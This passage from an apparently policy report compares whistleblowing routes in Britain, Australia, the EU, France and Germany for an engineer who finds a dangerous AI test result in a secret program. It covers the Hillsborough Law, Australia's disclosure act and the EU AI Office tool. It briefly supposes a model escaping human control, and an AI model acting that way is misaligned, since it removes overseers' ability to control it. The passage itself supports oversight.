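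The parliamentary committee is less open to individuals than the committees of the US Congress, because Britain has no statutory procedure for an employee to bring it a warning. The committee oversees the intelligence agencies and some related work in other departments, but not the AI Security Institute. An official who approached it uninvited would need permission to disclose a secret. An invitation to give evidence would offer her much more protection, because evidence a witness gives the committee in good faith cannot normally be used against her.

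The AI Security Institute could judge the engineer's test result better than anyone else in the table. But it has no duty to receive her report and cannot make another department answer questions. If her result were secret, she could commit an offence by showing it to the institute's staff without authority.

Campaigners and some members of Parliament have proposed an Office of the Whistleblower, which would set standards for employers and investigate how they treat people who speak up. Several private members' bills have included versions of it, but none has become law. In 2020 the Law Commission recommended an independent commissioner, which would suit the engineer better because the commissioner would investigate the danger itself. The commissioner would need to hire or borrow people who understand AI.

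### The candour bill

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, informally called the Hillsborough Law, is before Parliament. It would oblige public officials to tell the truth and assist official inquiries and investigations, making it harder to conceal what happened after something has gone wrong. The name refers to the 1989 stadium disaster in which 97 Liverpool football fans died, after which police covered up their own mistakes (Lawless, 2026, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*).

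The government at first wanted a softer rule for the intelligence agencies. In January 2026 a minister told MPs that the duty would have to apply differently to them (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 19th January 2026*, 2026). The government's proposed amendments that month would have let an agency head withhold secret information from an inquiry if national security required it or if the inquiry did not need it, according to the opposition in Hansard (2026). Campaigners objected, and the government postponed the debate.

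By July ministers had dropped the veto. The duty now applies to individual intelligence officers, with secure procedures for sensitive material, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*. Pete Weatherby, a barrister who co-wrote the original proposal, said in Garden Court North Chambers' *Garden Court North welcomes third reading for Hillsborough Law* (2026) that existing national security safeguards would apply in place of the veto. The Commons passed the bill unanimously on 14 July.

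The Conservatives proposed an amendment, reproduced by Westminster Brief, to restore the veto and extend it to the armed forces, the National Crime Agency and counter-terrorism police. They argued that the head of an inquiry might not recognise a damaging secret and that allies might worry about sharing intelligence. Labour MPs replied that inquiries already hold closed sessions and that telling an inquiry something is different from publishing it.

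Labour had the better argument, because the veto would have let an agency under investigation decide what the investigators saw. The inquiry into the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing had already found that MI5 did not give an accurate picture of its intelligence on the bomber. Two days after the vote, ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026) reported that the government planned to tighten oversight of MI5 because the agency had misled judges about an informant.

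The bill would do little for the engineer before an accident. The duty of candour applies to inquiries and investigations, and nobody is likely to investigate a test that officials have kept hidden. Ministers could extend the duty to other reviews, but they would have to know, or admit, that there was something to review. The bill might not cover her if she worked for a subcontractor. One amendment that MPs debated in July would have added subcontractors at every level. Another would have made each public body list the people a whistleblower may speak to in confidence, a simple reform that would help anyone in a secret program.

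The bill would also make it a crime for officials to mislead the public in certain serious ways. That might deter a department from announcing that a system had passed tests it had failed, but it would not deter the department from staying silent about the failure.

The bill was still not law in early December 2026. A vote on whether the bill should also cover members of Parliament was expected on 7 December, according to ExecProsec's petition *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*. Even after the bill passes, some parts will have to wait for official guidance.

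### Australia

Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 offers something Britain does not: a procedure that can end with a lawful disclosure of official information to a journalist. Current and former federal officials, members of the armed forces and the staff of government contractors can all use it. They can report conduct that unreasonably endangers health or safety, but not a policy they merely disagree with. It works in steps:

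1. The insider reports to a supervisor or an authorised officer in her agency, or in some cases to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal bodies.
2. The agency investigates, normally within 90 days.
3. If the investigation or the response is inadequate, she may tell anyone, including a reporter. She must reveal no more than necessary, and the disclosure must not be contrary to the public interest on balance.
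4. If she reasonably believes there is a substantial and imminent danger to health or safety, she may go public sooner.

An insider who follows the steps correctly has immunity from prosecution. But the last two steps exclude *intelligence information*, which covers material from the intelligence agencies and details of their technologies and methods. An engineer in an ordinary defence laboratory could therefore, in principle, show a reporter a test result marked SECRET, but an engineer at the Australian Signals Directorate could not. The defence engineer would still be taking a large risk, because a judge might later decide that the harm to security outweighed the benefit. Richard Boyle's case also showed that her immunity would not cover copying the evidence.

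Federal agencies recorded about 640 disclosures under the Act in 2014–15, its first full year, but the totals do not show how many concerned a secret danger. The Ombudsman can demand documents and question witnesses, but has no particular expertise in AI.

Staff of the intelligence agencies can go to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official whose staff hold high clearances. The inspector-general can enter an agency's premises, demand documents and question people under oath. The secrecy offences exempt people who give the office information for its work. No British person or body that can receive such reports combines such broad access with such strong powers.

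But the office mainly checks whether agencies act legally and properly. It would need outside help to judge whether a model was likely to escape human control, and Australia's new AI Safety Institute does not appear to have a formal role in such cases. The public sees only an annual report, which typically lists a handful of disclosures with little detail about their contents. Witness K had complained to this office, but the bugging he objected to became public in another way.

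In 2025, independent members of parliament introduced a bill to create a Whistleblower Protection Authority, which would advise and support people before and after they report. The bill does not appear to have become law. The advice might help the engineer most, because without it she could lose her immunity by going to the right person too early or too late in the process.

### The European Union, France and Germany

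The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety. It leaves national security to them and does not override their rules on classified information, so the engineer would have to rely on national law.

The EU's AI Act adds a specialised route for employees of AI companies. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an encrypted online tool for anonymous reports. Since 2 August 2026 the directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act against retaliation. The AI Office has technical experts and can demand documents and access to a model. It can propose fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. None of the other routes here combines as much AI expertise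 with as much power. The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports it has received.

The AI Act does not apply to systems that an organisation supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company built them. It can still apply to systems that also have other uses. Mistral, a French company, offers models to the public and also works with the French armed forces. A Mistral employee could report that a public model breached the Act, but not that a version built only for the army was dangerous.

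The tool is also meant for reporting breaches of the Act, and a frightening test result is not necessarily a breach. A developer could breach the Act by failing to assess a serious risk in its most capable models or failing to tell the AI Office about a serious incident.

| Route | Who may use it | Clearance and AI expertise | What the recipient can compel | Does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
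| EU AI Office | People who learn of an AI Act breach through work | Strong AI expertise; not designed for classified information | Documents and access to models | Possibly, if the Commission announces a decision |
| France's Defender of Rights | Workers, but not about defence secrets | No general access to defence secrets; no known AI specialism | Documents, except defence secrets | Through reports in general terms |
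| France's surveillance commission | Intelligence staff, about unlawful surveillance | Clearance; some technical staff | Records of surveillance | Through an annual report |
| Germany's Federal Office of Justice | Workers, but not about intelligence or most classified information | Neither, as far as is known | Information from employers | Through an annual summary |
| Germany's parliamentary oversight panel | Intelligence staff | Access to secrets; no known AI expertise | Files, interviews and site visits | Only if the panel votes to publish |
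| Germany's parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces | Soldiers | Access to many secrets; no known AI expertise | Files and answers, unless the defence minister refuses on secrecy grounds | Through an annual report to parliament |

The general whistleblowing offices in France and Germany can do little for someone in a secret program, although they receive many reports from others. France's Defender of Rights handled about 300 whistleblower cases in 2023, and the German office received about 400 reports in its first six months, from July 2023. German law protects a report containing classified information only if the information has the lowest marking and the person uses an internal office that her employer runs itself. The report must also concern a crime or certain other punishable offences, so a danger that breaks no law would not qualify.

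German soldiers and intelligence staff have better ways to report a danger than their British counterparts, who have no statutory right to take a concern directly to a parliamentary body. A soldier who thought an AI system was choosing targets badly could write to the parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces without going through her superiors. An intelligence employee can take a concern about her agency to an oversight panel of Bundestag members, and the agency may not punish her for doing so. The panel can then send for the files and question the people involved. But it meets in secret and can publish its assessment of a particular case only if two-thirds of the members present agree, so the governing parties can usually prevent publication.
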